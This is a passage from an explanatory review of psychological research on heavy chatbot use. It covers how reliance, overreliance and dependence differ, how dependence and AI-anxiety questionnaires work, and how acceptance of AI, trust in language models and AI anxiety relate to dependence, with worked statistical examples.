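# Psychological correlates of heavy chatbot use: AI anxiety, trust in language models, acceptance of AI and need for cognition

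## How heavy use, reliance and dependence differ

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent answers to almost any request. People use them to draft emails, write code, make everyday decisions and sometimes simply to talk. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, cites a count of more than 987 million users worldwide.

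Some people use chatbots far more than others, and some report that they struggle without them. Psychologists have begun to look for characteristics associated with such use and have focused on four in particular. Acceptance of AI is a favourable general attitude to the technology. AI anxiety is worry or fear about AI itself, such as about losing a job to it. Perceived trustworthiness is how accurate, safe and fair a user believes a language model to be. Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people rate both their attitudes and their use, and researchers then calculate how strongly the two are correlated.

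Findings about heavy chatbot use depend on what a survey counts as use. If it counts hours, a finding that people who like AI are "heavier users" may mean only that they spend more time with tools they like. If it measures unease when the chatbot is unavailable, the same finding would link a favourable attitude to difficulty in doing without it. AI anxiety could even be linked to fewer hours but more unease, since a worried person might open a chatbot less often and still feel unsafe working without one. Estimates of how many people have difficulty doing without AI also vary. Among the studies that Vasiliu reviews, 17% of 5,057 Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI at the first measurement, while 32.7% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates showed addictive patterns of use. Vasiliu attributes the spread to differences in questionnaires, cultures and study designs.

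### Five terms and two cases

Heavy use means using chatbots often or for long periods, whatever the effect on the user. Researchers treat it as a quantity. In *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, respondents place their daily use in one of five bands, from under thirty minutes to over four hours. The ChatGPT Usage Scale in *Harnessing Self-Control and AI* has eight statements, such as "I use ChatGPT for my course assignments", which respondents rate from "never" to "always". Neither measure covers how a person feels when the chatbot is unavailable.

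Reliance means using a chatbot's output or help to do a task or make a decision, and the term does not imply harm. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes it as functional trust in a system that seems competent and reliable. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) compares it to how people have long relied on calculators, search engines and memory aids.

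Overreliance means accepting a chatbot's output, or handing work to it, more than its accuracy or the task warrants. Accepting answers unchecked is sensible if the chatbot is nearly always right on that kind of question, so identifying overreliance requires knowing how accurate the answers are. The purpose of the task also matters, because a student who hands over a coding exercise may get a correct program but miss the practice that the exercise was for. Dagnino and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had worked with AI assistance did markedly worse at problem-solving and coding once the assistance was gone.

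Dependence is difficulty or unease in doing without a chatbot, as reported on a questionnaire. It is not a diagnosis. Instrumental dependence concerns decisions and mental work, while relationship dependence means treating a chatbot as a companion or a substitute for company. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) similarly distinguished functional dependence, as in drafting emails or translating, from socio-emotional dependence, in which the user seeks comfort and social validation. They stress that relying on ChatGPT for company does not in itself lead to addiction.

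Problematic use involves loss of control, distress, or harm to work, study or relationships. As a provisional guide, Vasiliu proposes four signs: failed attempts to cut down, damage to daily functioning, use of the chatbot to manage moods, and continued use despite known bad consequences. Neither the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-5-TR) nor the World Health Organization's classification of diseases (ICD-11) contains a disorder of chatbot use.

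A programmer who works with a chatbot for six hours a day and feels no distress about it is a heavy user and relies on the chatbot for most of the working day. Whether this is also overreliance depends on whether the programmer reads and tests the code before using it. To judge dependence, a researcher would have to ask what happens when the service is down. A programmer who grumbles and works more slowly is hardly dependent. Nothing in the description suggests problematic use.

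A person might use a chatbot for only twenty minutes a day but be unable to make a decision without it. A survey of daily minutes would put this person in the lowest band of use, even though their instrumental dependence is severe. Overreliance is also likely, because they ask for advice on choices that don't require it, such as what to have for lunch. The use becomes problematic if the inability to decide distresses them or interferes with work and relationships, which it probably does when the chatbot is unavailable.

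Published definitions differ in how they classify the hesitant user. Vasiliu places problematic use at the base of a pyramid, dependence above it and addiction at the top. Each level includes the one below, so anyone who is dependent is also a problematic user, although Vasiliu's definition of dependence does not require loss of control or clear impairment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, define dependence as a persistent and intense need that results from excessive use and leads to significant impairment. Twenty minutes a day is hardly excessive, so the hesitant user may not be dependent under their definition. Chen and colleagues based this wording on interviews with 31 Chinese college students, chosen because they rated their own dependence above the average of the 64 screened, and a definition drawn from such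 a group will naturally include both heavy use and harm.

### The main questionnaires

In dependence questionnaires, respondents rate a list of statements, called items, on a scale that usually runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher adds or averages the ratings. The questionnaires differ in the content of their items.

Yu, Chen and Yang developed the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale with 1,040 Taiwanese adults, basing it on the criteria for internet gaming disorder, which the DSM lists as a condition for further study. Its 11 items cover symptoms such as preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more and more of the activity), loss of control and conflict with other parts of life. Each item is scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 11 to 44. Vasiliu gives a maximum of 55, which would require a five-point answer scale. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative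 artificial intelligence use* uses a six-item scale with a comparable item, "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success" (GAI is generative AI).

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items, each answered on a seven-point scale. One item, "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable", closely fits the definition of dependence. Other items concern trust in the answers and difficulty controlling the time spent. Researchers disagree about what the total score means. Yankouskaya and colleagues think the scale mainly records observable patterns of use and leaves out feelings, but the item about anxiety contradicts this. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats the scores as degrees of reliance and explicitly not as evidence of addiction or problematic use. As *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University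 Students* notes, the scale has no clinical cut-off, so no score separates dependent people from the rest.

Morales-García and colleagues built the Dependence on AI scale with 528 university students. Its five items give a total score from 5 to 25. Dagnino and colleagues list its components as a feeling of vulnerability, concern about relevance and performance, the need to maintain an up-to-date image, the search for external validation, and fear of personal obsolescence. Little of this concerns the time people spend with a chatbot, and fear of obsolescence is similar to AI anxiety, so a correlation between this scale and AI anxiety is partly due to their overlapping content.

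The LLM Dependence Scale by Li and colleagues gives two scores. "Functional dependence" reflects trust in the model's output, and Dagnino and colleagues regard it as closer to harmless reliance. "Existential dependence" covers withdrawal, tolerance and impaired functioning, though Yankouskaya and colleagues instead describe it in terms of identity, emotional regulation and companionship. Under either description, the programmer could score high on functional dependence and low on existential dependence.

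Yankouskaya and colleagues designed the LLM-D12 because they doubted that symptoms of addiction capture what happens between people and language models. They began with 26 items on four themes: personal relevance, one-sided bonds with the model, productivity, and over-reliance in decisions. They surveyed 526 adults in the United Kingdom about the model they used most, with a six-point answer scale that has no neutral middle. After they dropped the items that performed poorly, the remaining twelve fell into two groups of six. One group measures instrumental dependence, for example "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy", and the other measures relationship dependence, for example "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". People who score high on one tend to score high on the other, but treating all twelve items as one group fitted the answers much worse. *Developing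 and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) reports the same two groups among Spanish speakers, although some of the items on companionship varied in strength between languages.

A programmer who consults the model on design choices might strongly agree with four of the six instrumental items. These say that the model is the "go-to" for help with decisions, that tasks feel more rewarding with it, that time slips by unnoticed, and that the user turns to it even for decisions they could make alone. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026) classes this last item as cognitive offloading, which means relying on the model to save mental effort. If the programmer strongly disagrees with the items on lost confidence and unease, the total is 26 out of 36. The hesitant user would strongly agree with those two items and the "go-to" item, and might give a 4 to two others and a 1 to the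 item on losing track of time, for a total of 27. The totals are almost equal, so a reader needs the individual answers to see that the hesitant user is uneasy without the chatbot and the programmer is not.

Other scales combine even more kinds of use in one score. The GAI Dependence Scale of Zhang, Leng and Xu includes "I use GAI more frequently", which describes heavy use, and "I completely trust the information provided by GAI", which suggests overreliance, along with items on discomfort without the tool. The 22-item AI Dependence Scale, used in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, combines "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" with items on delegating nearly all academic work and on failed attempts to cut down. By contrast, *The association between large language model dependence and academic anxiety*, a study of nursing students, treats dependence and "AI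 addiction" as separate variables.

### The 2026 scoping review

Dagnino and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied and how, without grading the quality of each study. They searched two large databases of scientific publications in July 2025. From 1,664 records they kept 37 peer-reviewed studies of problematic use, overreliance, addiction or dependence involving generative AI or simply "AI". Three of the studies appeared in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Seventeen came from China, four from Peru and three from the Philippines. Twenty sampled college or university students, and the largest sample was 3,843 adolescents. Almost all were surveys, most of them conducted at a single point in time.

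The reviewers sorted the studies into three strands according to how each defined its subject:

- Compulsive use, which researchers usually describe in the language of behavioural addiction (16 studies).
- Cognitive overreliance, in which AI replaces a person's own skills and judgement (nine studies).
- Emotional dependence, in which the user forms a bond with the system (six studies).

Two studies belonged to two strands, and eight gave no definition. Dagnino and colleagues then regrouped the studies by what their questionnaire items covered. Thirteen measured compulsive use and six measured cognitive overreliance. Only three measured emotional dependence, because several studies of emotional bonds had borrowed their items from addiction research.

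The strands have different correlates, so the choice of measure matters a great deal for the four characteristics. Compulsive use was associated with depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Cognitive overreliance was associated with academic stress, high expectations of what AI can do, and trust in AI. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, an anxious attachment style, and a view of the chatbot as warm or human-like. The evidence is limited, and even the most studied link, between compulsive use and depression, rests on four studies. Academic stress may be prominent partly because students filled in most of the questionnaires. The strands also overlap, since one study that measured emotional attachment to a companion chatbot also found tolerance and withdrawal.

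### Correlation, β and explained variance

Suppose that 300 students fill in one questionnaire on one afternoon. It measures their acceptance of AI, their daily hours with a chatbot and their dependence. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1 they rise and fall together exactly, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. If acceptance and dependence correlate at r = 0.40, students who accept AI more tend to report more dependence, with many exceptions. Squaring r gives the explained variance, R², which is 0.16 in this example, so acceptance accounts for 16% of the variance in dependence among students. The word "explained" does not imply a cause here.

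Now say that hours of use correlate at 0.50 with dependence and also at 0.50 with acceptance. Part of the link between acceptance and dependence may then reflect the fact that students who accept AI spend more hours with it. A standardised coefficient, β, removes that part. It is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation of a predictor when the other predictors stay the same. (A standard deviation is a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average.) With two predictors the calculation is short:

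β for acceptance = (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.20

The same calculation gives 0.40 for hours. If the standard deviation of the dependence score is 6 points, a student whose acceptance is one standard deviation higher than that of another student with equal hours will score 1.2 points higher on dependence, on average. Together, acceptance and hours explain 28% of the variance in dependence, which is less than the sum of their separate shares, 16% and 25%, because the two are correlated.

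The survey is cross-sectional, meaning it measures everything at one time. Acceptance may lead students to depend on chatbots, but students who cannot do without a chatbot may also come to approve of AI, or a demanding course may increase both. A β is adjusted only for the predictors the researcher included, and it cannot show whether acceptance or dependence came first.

Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, gave 301 adults both that scale and the Dependence on AI scale of Morales-García and colleagues. Scores on the two scales correlated at r = 0.517, so they share about 27% of their variance. Some of the remaining variance is measurement error. Even so, the two scales, which researchers often treat as near equivalents, rank people quite differently, and an attitude that correlates with one may not correlate as strongly with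 the other.

In the survey behind the LLM-D12, which also measured all four characteristics, Yankouskaya and colleagues tried to predict dependence from how often people used their model, where they used it, on what device, and whether they typed or also spoke. Together, these explained only 16% of the variance in instrumental dependence and 19% in relationship dependence. One extra point of frequency, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with 1.36 more points of instrumental dependence and 0.68 more points of relationship dependence, each on a scale from 6 to 36. (The paper prints these two figures as β, but they are in raw points, not standard deviations.) The researchers had excluded people who did not use language models, and most respondents were frequent users, averaging 8.49 out of 10. A sample with more occasional users might show a closer link.

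## Acceptance of AI and dependence on chatbots

Patterns of use explained less than a fifth of the variance in dependence in the LLM-D12 survey, and users' opinions of AI may explain some of the rest. Acceptance of AI is the broadest of these opinions because it concerns AI as a whole rather than chatbots in particular.

Acceptance of AI is distinct from believing that a tool is useful, intending to use it, or actually using it, though these are easily confused. A lawyer may think that AI will do society more harm than good but work for a firm that wants a chatbot summary of every contract. This lawyer has a low acceptance of AI but finds the summaries useful, plans to keep producing them and opens the chatbot every day. Conversely, a retired teacher may admire AI without ever having tried a chatbot.

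Researchers define acceptance of AI differently. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) divide it into an attitudinal part (favourable feelings and beliefs about an AI system) and a behavioural part (the decision to use it and the first use). In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) treat acceptance as the intention to use AI, with attitudes among its predictors. The "ChatGPT Acceptance Scale" in *Personality and acceptance as predictors of ChatGPT use* (De Winter, Dodou and Eisma, 2024) covers usefulness, enjoyment and worries such as the misuse of personal data.

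### Models of technology acceptance

Much of this vocabulary comes from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. In this model, people who expect a technology to improve their work and to be easy to use form a favourable attitude to it, which leads them to intend to use it and then to use it. The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (2003) replaces "perceived usefulness" with "performance expectancy" and adds the influence of other people. The two terms mean nearly the same thing, and many authors use them interchangeably.

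These models are meant to predict uptake, so they treat use as the last step. This suits an organisation that wants its staff to adopt new software, but not the study of dependence. The models do not distinguish the programmer described earlier, who grumbles when the service is down, from the hesitant user, who cannot make a decision without it. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* (Montag & Elhai, 2025) similarly argues that a positive attitude may help people to take up a productive tool but may also lead to overreliance or overuse.

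Researchers usually explain chatbot dependence with the I-PACE model (Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution), which Brand and colleagues developed in 2016 to explain disorders of internet use such as compulsive gaming and gambling. In this model, personal traits influence how someone feels and thinks in a given situation, and those responses, reinforced by repeated use, can weaken control over the behaviour. The expectation that a chatbot will produce better results for little effort is one of the thoughts that feed this cycle. The belief that a chatbot is useful, which acceptance models treat as a reason to adopt it, is therefore also a possible risk factor for dependence.

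### The ATAI and GAAIS scales

The Attitudes Towards AI scale (ATAI), by Sindermann and colleagues, has only five items, which Montag and Elhai list:

- Acceptance: "I trust artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind".
- Fear: "I fear artificial intelligence" and two predictions, one that AI will destroy humankind and the other that many people will lose their jobs because of it.

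The acceptance and fear subscales are scored separately. Montag and Elhai used answers from 1 to 5, so acceptance ran from 2 to 10 and fear from 3 to 15. *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated* used answers from 0 to 10, so raw scores from the two studies are not comparable. Acceptance and fear are not simply opposites, since someone can expect AI both to benefit humankind and to destroy many jobs. Among the 956 German social media users Montag and Elhai studied, the two correlated at about −0.50 in men and −0.53 in women, so they shared little more than a quarter of their variance.

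One of the two acceptance items measures trust in AI, so a correlation between acceptance and perceived trustworthiness is partly a correlation of trust with itself. The score can also hide differences between respondents. Someone who gives 5 for benefit and 2 for trust gets the same score of 7 as someone who gives 2 for benefit and 5 for trust, although the second person seems much more likely to accept a chatbot's answer unchecked.

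The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), by Schepman and Rodway, is longer, with 12 positive and eight negative items on a five-point scale. The positive items include "I am impressed by what artificial intelligence can do" and "Much of society will benefit from a future full of Artificial Intelligence". The negative items include "I find artificial intelligence sinister" and "Artificial intelligence is used to spy on people". According to *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, the developers advise against adding the two subscales into one total. The Spanish version reverses the negative items, so a high score on either subscale means a favourable view. In the Hungarian version, a high score on the negative subscale means an unfavourable view, so the same relationship can produce correlations with opposite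 signs in the two countries.

Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025) produced the Hungarian version, described in *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, and tested it on 704 people from university communities, four fifths of them women. The GAAIS differs from the ATAI in that none of its positive items mentions trust, but two concern the wish to use AI ("I would like to use artificial intelligence in my own job" and "I am interested in using artificial intelligence systems in my daily life"). These two items were the most closely tied to the positive subscale as a whole. A high positive score therefore partly reflects an intention to use AI, which the acceptance models treat as a separate, later step.

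Second, the item "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" fitted the negative subscale poorly, correlating at only 0.10 with the other negative items. Schepman and Rodway had found the same problem with the original. People who like AI are apparently about as likely as people who dislike it to agree that it makes mistakes. How accurate people think AI is and how much they like it are therefore at least partly separate, which the ATAI's acceptance score cannot show because it includes a trust item.

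### Acceptance and the amount of use

Li and colleagues combined 287 effect sizes from 136 experiments and similar studies, with more than 119,000 participants. Every study compared people's response to an AI system with their response to a human doing the same task, such as giving financial advice. On average, people slightly preferred humans, by 0.15 standard deviations (d = −0.15), which puts the average response to AI at about the 44th percentile of responses to a human. This preference has weakened over time. It also varied greatly between studies, and the researchers tried to find out why.

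People accepted AI more readily when they saw it as more capable than a human at the task, and when it was general-purpose rather than specialised. They accepted it less when it acted on its own instead of advising, when the task involved moral judgement or private information, and when it had human-like features. In the scoping review by Dagnino and colleagues, however, emotional dependence went with seeing a chatbot as warm or human-like. A human voice or personality may put people off at first but lead some of those who keep using the chatbot to become attached to it. But only 18 of the 287 effect sizes involved human-like AI, and the two bodies of work measured quite different things.

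Li and colleagues' analysis provides little evidence about dependence because it limits behavioural acceptance to the choice to use AI and the first use, before AI use becomes part of daily routine. A participant who picks an algorithm's forecast over an expert's has accepted AI by this measure, but the experiment does not test whether the participant could later manage without the algorithm.

Samaniego Cho and colleagues combined 40 studies and tested a chain of associations like the one in the technology acceptance model. Perceived usefulness and performance expectancy predicted the intention to use AI only indirectly, through trust and attitudes. This supports the view that finding a tool useful is different from approving of it. But intending to use AI is even further from dependence than using it for the first time, and neither meta-analysis included dependence as an outcome.

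De Winter and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in September 2023 and another 2,000 in March 2024, mostly working adults and students from more than 30 countries. Respondents rated how often they used ChatGPT on a seven-point scale from "never" to "every day". People who found ChatGPT effective and pleasant to use tended to use it more often (r = 0.57 in the first survey and 0.59 in the second), and people with more concerns about it tended to use it less often (r = −0.36 and −0.31). A general tendency to trust machines, measured in the first survey, was more weakly correlated with frequency of use (r = 0.22).

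Rózsa and colleagues found something similar with the GAAIS. Among the 260 respondents with data on how often they used AI, frequency of use correlated at 0.48 with positive attitudes and at −0.14 with negative attitudes. The two items about wanting to use AI probably raise the first correlation. Even so, both studies suggest that people who like AI use it more. There is less evidence on whether they also find it harder to do without.

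### Acceptance and dependence

In *Problematic Dependency on Large Language Models vs. Attitudes Towards Them*, Rizvi, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance and fear of language models, along with instrumental and relationship dependence on them, in 526 people in the United Kingdom and 250 in Arab countries. They used canonical correlation analysis, which weights the two attitudes and the two kinds of dependence so that the combined scores correlate as strongly as possible. In both samples, higher acceptance was strongly associated with greater dependence, and fear contributed little to the correlation.

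The researchers then asked whether perceived trustworthiness changes these links, which statisticians call moderation. To test for it, a researcher adds a product of two predictors to the equation. With every score in standard deviations and invented coefficients, the result might be:

dependence = 0.30 × acceptance + 0.20 × trust + 0.10 × (acceptance × trust)

Among users with average trust in language models, each additional standard deviation of acceptance is associated with a 0.30 increase in dependence. The increase is 0.40 among users whose trust is one standard deviation above average and 0.20 among those one standard deviation below. The British results followed this pattern for both kinds of dependence, with acceptance more strongly associated with dependence among people who thought language models trustworthy. In the Arab sample, trust instead strengthened a negative association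 between fear and dependence. Fearful users reported less dependence than unafraid ones, and the difference was larger among those who trusted the models. Perhaps people who distrust language models depend on them so little that fear cannot reduce their dependence further.

The difference between the samples may be cultural, as Rizvi and colleagues suggest, or it may arise because the Arab sample was less than half the size of the British one, and moderation is hard to detect in small samples. The wording of the acceptance items could also matter. If one of them is about trust, as in the ATAI, then the product of acceptance and trust partly reflects trust squared. The British result could then mean only that dependence rises more steeply at high levels of trust, with general approval of AI adding little.

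Rahman, Ali and Yankouskaya (2026), in *Uncovering the Nexus Between Attitudes Toward LLMs and Problematic Dependency on Them*, used the same four scores to group 526 British users by latent profile analysis, which identifies respondents with similar patterns of answers. They found two groups, which they called dependence-oriented and independence-oriented. The dependence-oriented users had higher acceptance and more relationship dependence, found language models more helpful in personal matters, and reported more depression and anxiety. The independence-oriented users treated the models as practical tools and hardly at all as company.

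The researchers used both dependence and acceptance scores to form the groups, so the dependent group's higher acceptance is not independent evidence of a link between the two. Depression, anxiety and the context of use are more informative because they were not used to form the groups. Two groups are also a coarse division. The programmer, who scores fairly high on instrumental dependence but does not seek company from the model, would probably fall among the independence-oriented users despite organizing the working day around it. The method can also divide a population into high and low scorers even when scores vary smoothly and there are no distinct types.

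The British samples of Rizvi and colleagues and of Rahman and colleagues almost certainly come from the same survey as the LLM-D12 sample, since all three are the same size and Yankouskaya is an author of all three papers. The British evidence that acceptance goes with dependence on language models is therefore a single result analysed in several ways, and the Arab sample is the only separate check on it among these studies.

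Studies of other technology give mixed support for the idea that acceptance of AI is a risk factor for dependence. Rózsa and colleagues mention problematic interactions with both the internet and AI in their conclusions, but their questionnaire on problematic use covered only the internet. Positive attitudes to AI had practically no correlation with problematic internet use (0.01 to 0.03 on the three subscales) and went with slightly better mental health. Negative attitudes correlated with obsessive preoccupation with the internet (0.29), sensitivity to anxiety and a less clear sense of self. If dependence on chatbots resembled problematic internet use, these results would be evidence against acceptance being a risk factor.

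Montag and Elhai found the opposite pattern for social media. In their German sample, ATAI acceptance correlated with problematic use at 0.27 in men and 0.12 in women, while fear was at most weakly linked to it. The extra time that accepting people spent on social media accounted for only about an eighth of the association. However, many users do not know how much AI the platforms contain, and Montag and Elhai suggest that a general enthusiasm for technology might explain both acceptance of AI and overuse of social media. The same could be true of chatbots, and a study that also measured enthusiasm for other gadgets could test this.

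### Performance expectancy among students

Most studies of dependence on chatbots have measured performance expectancy, the belief that AI will improve one's own results, which is narrower than acceptance of AI. Zhong, Luo and Lyu (2024), in *How Do Personal Attributes Shape AI Dependency in Chinese Higher Education Context?*, surveyed 958 students who had used ChatGPT for academic work. Performance expectancy predicted dependence (β = 0.242). Anxiety, irritation and hopelessness about study did not predict dependence directly, but students with more of these feelings expected more of ChatGPT, and higher expectations were associated with dependence. Frequency of use did not predict dependence, but 83% of the students chose one of the top two frequency categories, so there was little variation in which to detect a link.

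Liu and Liu (2026), in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning*, found a similar figure in a larger sample of 1,869 Chinese students. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.314 with a dependence scale that covers distress, negative consequences and withdrawal. Students who found AI more useful also reported planning and checking their own learning less, and procrastinating more. These two habits accounted for 36% of the association, and usefulness still predicted dependence after controlling for both (β = 0.194). Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency*, propose that loss of confidence in one's own ability also links the two. In their survey of 576 students, those who believed more strongly in AI's effectiveness reported a greater loss of confidence, which was associated with more dependence. The researchers suggest that each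 quick success with AI raises expectations of the tool and removes a chance to succeed unaided.

Results conflict most on academic self-efficacy, a student's confidence in their ability to study successfully. Huang and Wu (2025), in *The chain mediating effect of academic anxiety and performance expectations*, found no direct link between self-efficacy and reliance on generative AI among 337 students at a Chinese university, only indirect links through academic anxiety and performance expectations. Two studies from northern Peru reported opposite results. Acosta-Enriquez, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The mediating role of academic stress, critical thinking and performance expectations*, found that more confident students were more dependent (β = 0.444, 676 students). Marquez Yauri, León Luyo and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Self-Efficacy and Dependence on Artificial Intelligence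 in Peruvian Higher Education*, found that more confident students were much less dependent (β = −0.707, 430 students).

On performance expectancy itself the two Peruvian studies point the same way. Marquez Yauri and colleagues give it a β of 0.707, which looks far stronger than the Chinese results. But β is the association with self-efficacy held constant, and confident students in this sample also expected more of AI (β = 0.55). The plain correlation between expectancy and dependence follows from the published coefficients:

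r = 0.707 + (−0.707 × 0.55) = 0.32

That is almost the same as Liu and Liu's 0.314. The β is large because more confident people tend to have higher expectations but lower dependence, which hides part of the link between expectations and dependence until the researcher controls for confidence.

Acosta-Enriquez and colleagues report that self-efficacy was linked to dependence through academic stress and then performance expectations, with an effect of 0.325. The size of this effect is doubtful because adding it to the direct effect of 0.444 and the effect of 0.398 through stress alone gives 1.17, and the total standardised effect of a single starting variable should not exceed 1. At least one of the figures probably describes one step on a path rather than the whole path. The result still supports a link between performance expectations and dependence, but it cannot show how strong the link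 is.

The clearest exception is *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* (Liu, Zhuang and Wang, 2026), in which perceived usefulness correlated with dependence at only 0.093 among 229 students at two Chinese universities. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.04 and 0.22, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap from 0.31. Dependence did correlate positively with trust (r = 0.343) and with academic stress.

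The studies may disagree partly because their questionnaires use different questions. Zhong and colleagues counted agreement that ChatGPT's information is "accurate and reliable for my academic work" as performance expectancy, whereas Liu, Zhuang and Wang measured trust separately and asked about usefulness with items such as "On the whole, I think AI is very helpful to my learning". Some of the apparent effect of performance expectancy in Zhong and colleagues' study may therefore be an effect of trust. Trust cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Liu and Liu still found a clear link, and the example they give from their usefulness scale is about saving time when searching for information. Their dependence scale also measures different things from the seven items on writing students' dependence, which Liu, Zhuang and Wang adapted partly from a scale about Facebook.

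## AI anxiety and chatbot use

A person who accepts AI may still worry about it. People can also have AI anxiety without ever using a chatbot, as when a warehouse worker worries about a plan to automate the warehouse. Anxiety does not determine how people will behave, since one anxious worker may avoid AI while another practises with it every evening.

### The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale

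Researchers often measure AI anxiety with the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in 2019. It has 21 items, rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). According to *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, they fall into four parts:

- Learning (eight items), for example "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious".
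- Job replacement (six items), for example "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job".
- Sociotechnical blindness (four items), for example "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may make us dependent".
- AI configuration (three items), which concerns human-like machines, for example "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary".

Researchers define "sociotechnical blindness" differently. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of oncology nurses, defines it as misconceptions about how far AI can act on its own or malfunction. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, describe it as the sense that society is overlooking AI's risks and biases. The fear subscale of the ATAI, the short attitude scale described earlier, is narrower than the Wang and Wang scale and has no item on learning.

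The total runs from 21 to 147, and very different people can get the same total. An illustrator might be sure that AI will replace illustrators but have no trouble learning to use it. If she gives 7 to all six job items and 1 to everything else, she scores 57. An office clerk with no fear for his job might dread the training course. If he gives 5 to half the learning items, 6 to the other half and 1 to everything else, he also scores 57. The job item above refers to "someone's job", so a judge with lifelong tenure could agree with it without being personally worried.

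The scale is highly reliable in the sense that its items rise and fall together. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. Yıldırım, Gündüz and Şahin (2026), in *Reliability generalization of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, pooled 15 studies with 4,975 respondents and obtained an alpha of 0.949 for the whole scale. An adapted version by Akkaya and colleagues reached 0.878 across ten studies. Alpha depends on the number of items, k, and on the average correlation between them, r̄:

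α = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

With 21 items, an alpha of 0.949 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.47, so a long questionnaire can be very reliable even if it combines several worries that are at most moderately related. *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* reports that the eight learning items had an alpha of 0.974 in Wang and Wang's original study. That implies an average correlation of about 0.82, so these items are close to paraphrases of one another. They also make up more than a third of the scale, so the total leans towards worry about learning, like the clerk's.

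### Anxiety about AI, anxiety without AI and general anxiety

The programmer from the earlier example may fear that AI will take over programming and still work calmly through an afternoon when the chatbot is down. The hesitant user may find the same afternoon unbearable without fearing AI at all. Only the programmer has AI anxiety, because the hesitant user is anxious about being without AI, which is part of dependence.

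Junga Kim, Chunsik Lee and Joon Soo Lim call this second feeling "noAIphobia", after "nomophobia", the anxiety people feel without their phones. Dolan (2026), in *NoAIphobia*, reports on their survey of 393 college students in the United States, all of whom had used generative AI for coursework that semester. Their average age was about 29, and roughly half were graduate students. Students who depended more on AI reported more noAIphobia, and those with more noAIphobia were keener to keep using AI. More dependent students also had a greater fear that classmates and instructors would think them lazy or dishonest, and students with more of this fear had a weaker intention to keep using AI. The link between dependence and fear of judgement was stronger among students who cared a great deal about academic integrity.

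Dependence includes unease at doing without a chatbot, so scales for dependence and noAIphobia measure nearly the same thing. The link between them is therefore weak evidence that dependence produces anxiety. The result about fear of judgement is more informative because that fear is not part of dependence.

*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* measured general anxiety rather than anxiety about AI. In the study, 200 students in Paraguay completed the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, scored from 8 to 56, and the GAD-7, a seven-question screening questionnaire for anxiety symptoms, scored from 0 to 21. The 37.5% of students who scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, which suggests a probable anxiety disorder, averaged 23.77 on dependence, compared with 20.68 for the others. The difference was small (0.29 standard deviations) and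 barely significant (p = 0.046). General anxiety no longer predicted dependence after adjustment for age, sex, type of university and field of study (β = 0.08, p = 0.276).

The adjustment itself probably had little to do with this. The comparison of averages split the students at the threshold, whereas the adjusted analysis used their full GAD-7 scores, which correlated with dependence at only 0.07 before any adjustment. Splitting a scale at one point can produce a small difference that the full scale does not support. The researchers also looked for a curved relationship between general anxiety and dependence and found none. The correlation was low even though the dependence scale includes an item about feeling anxious without chatbots, which should have raised it if it had any effect.

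*Anxiety and depression associated with the dependent use of generative artificial intelligence* (Chavez Sosa and Huancahuire-Vega, 2026) did find that general anxiety was positively associated with dependence among 187 medical students in Peru. It measured dependence with the five-item Dependence on AI scale of Morales-García and colleagues. Several of the scale's items describe worries, so people who worry about most things may score high whether or not they need a chatbot. The two studies' results may differ because they used different dependence scales.

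### Avoidance and the fear of falling behind

Researchers have made two opposed predictions about AI anxiety and chatbot use. One is that anxious people avoid chatbots. Avoidance brings relief but also deprives people of experience that might correct their fears, so anxiety and avoidance sustain each other. On this view, people with more AI anxiety should use chatbots less and therefore depend on them less.

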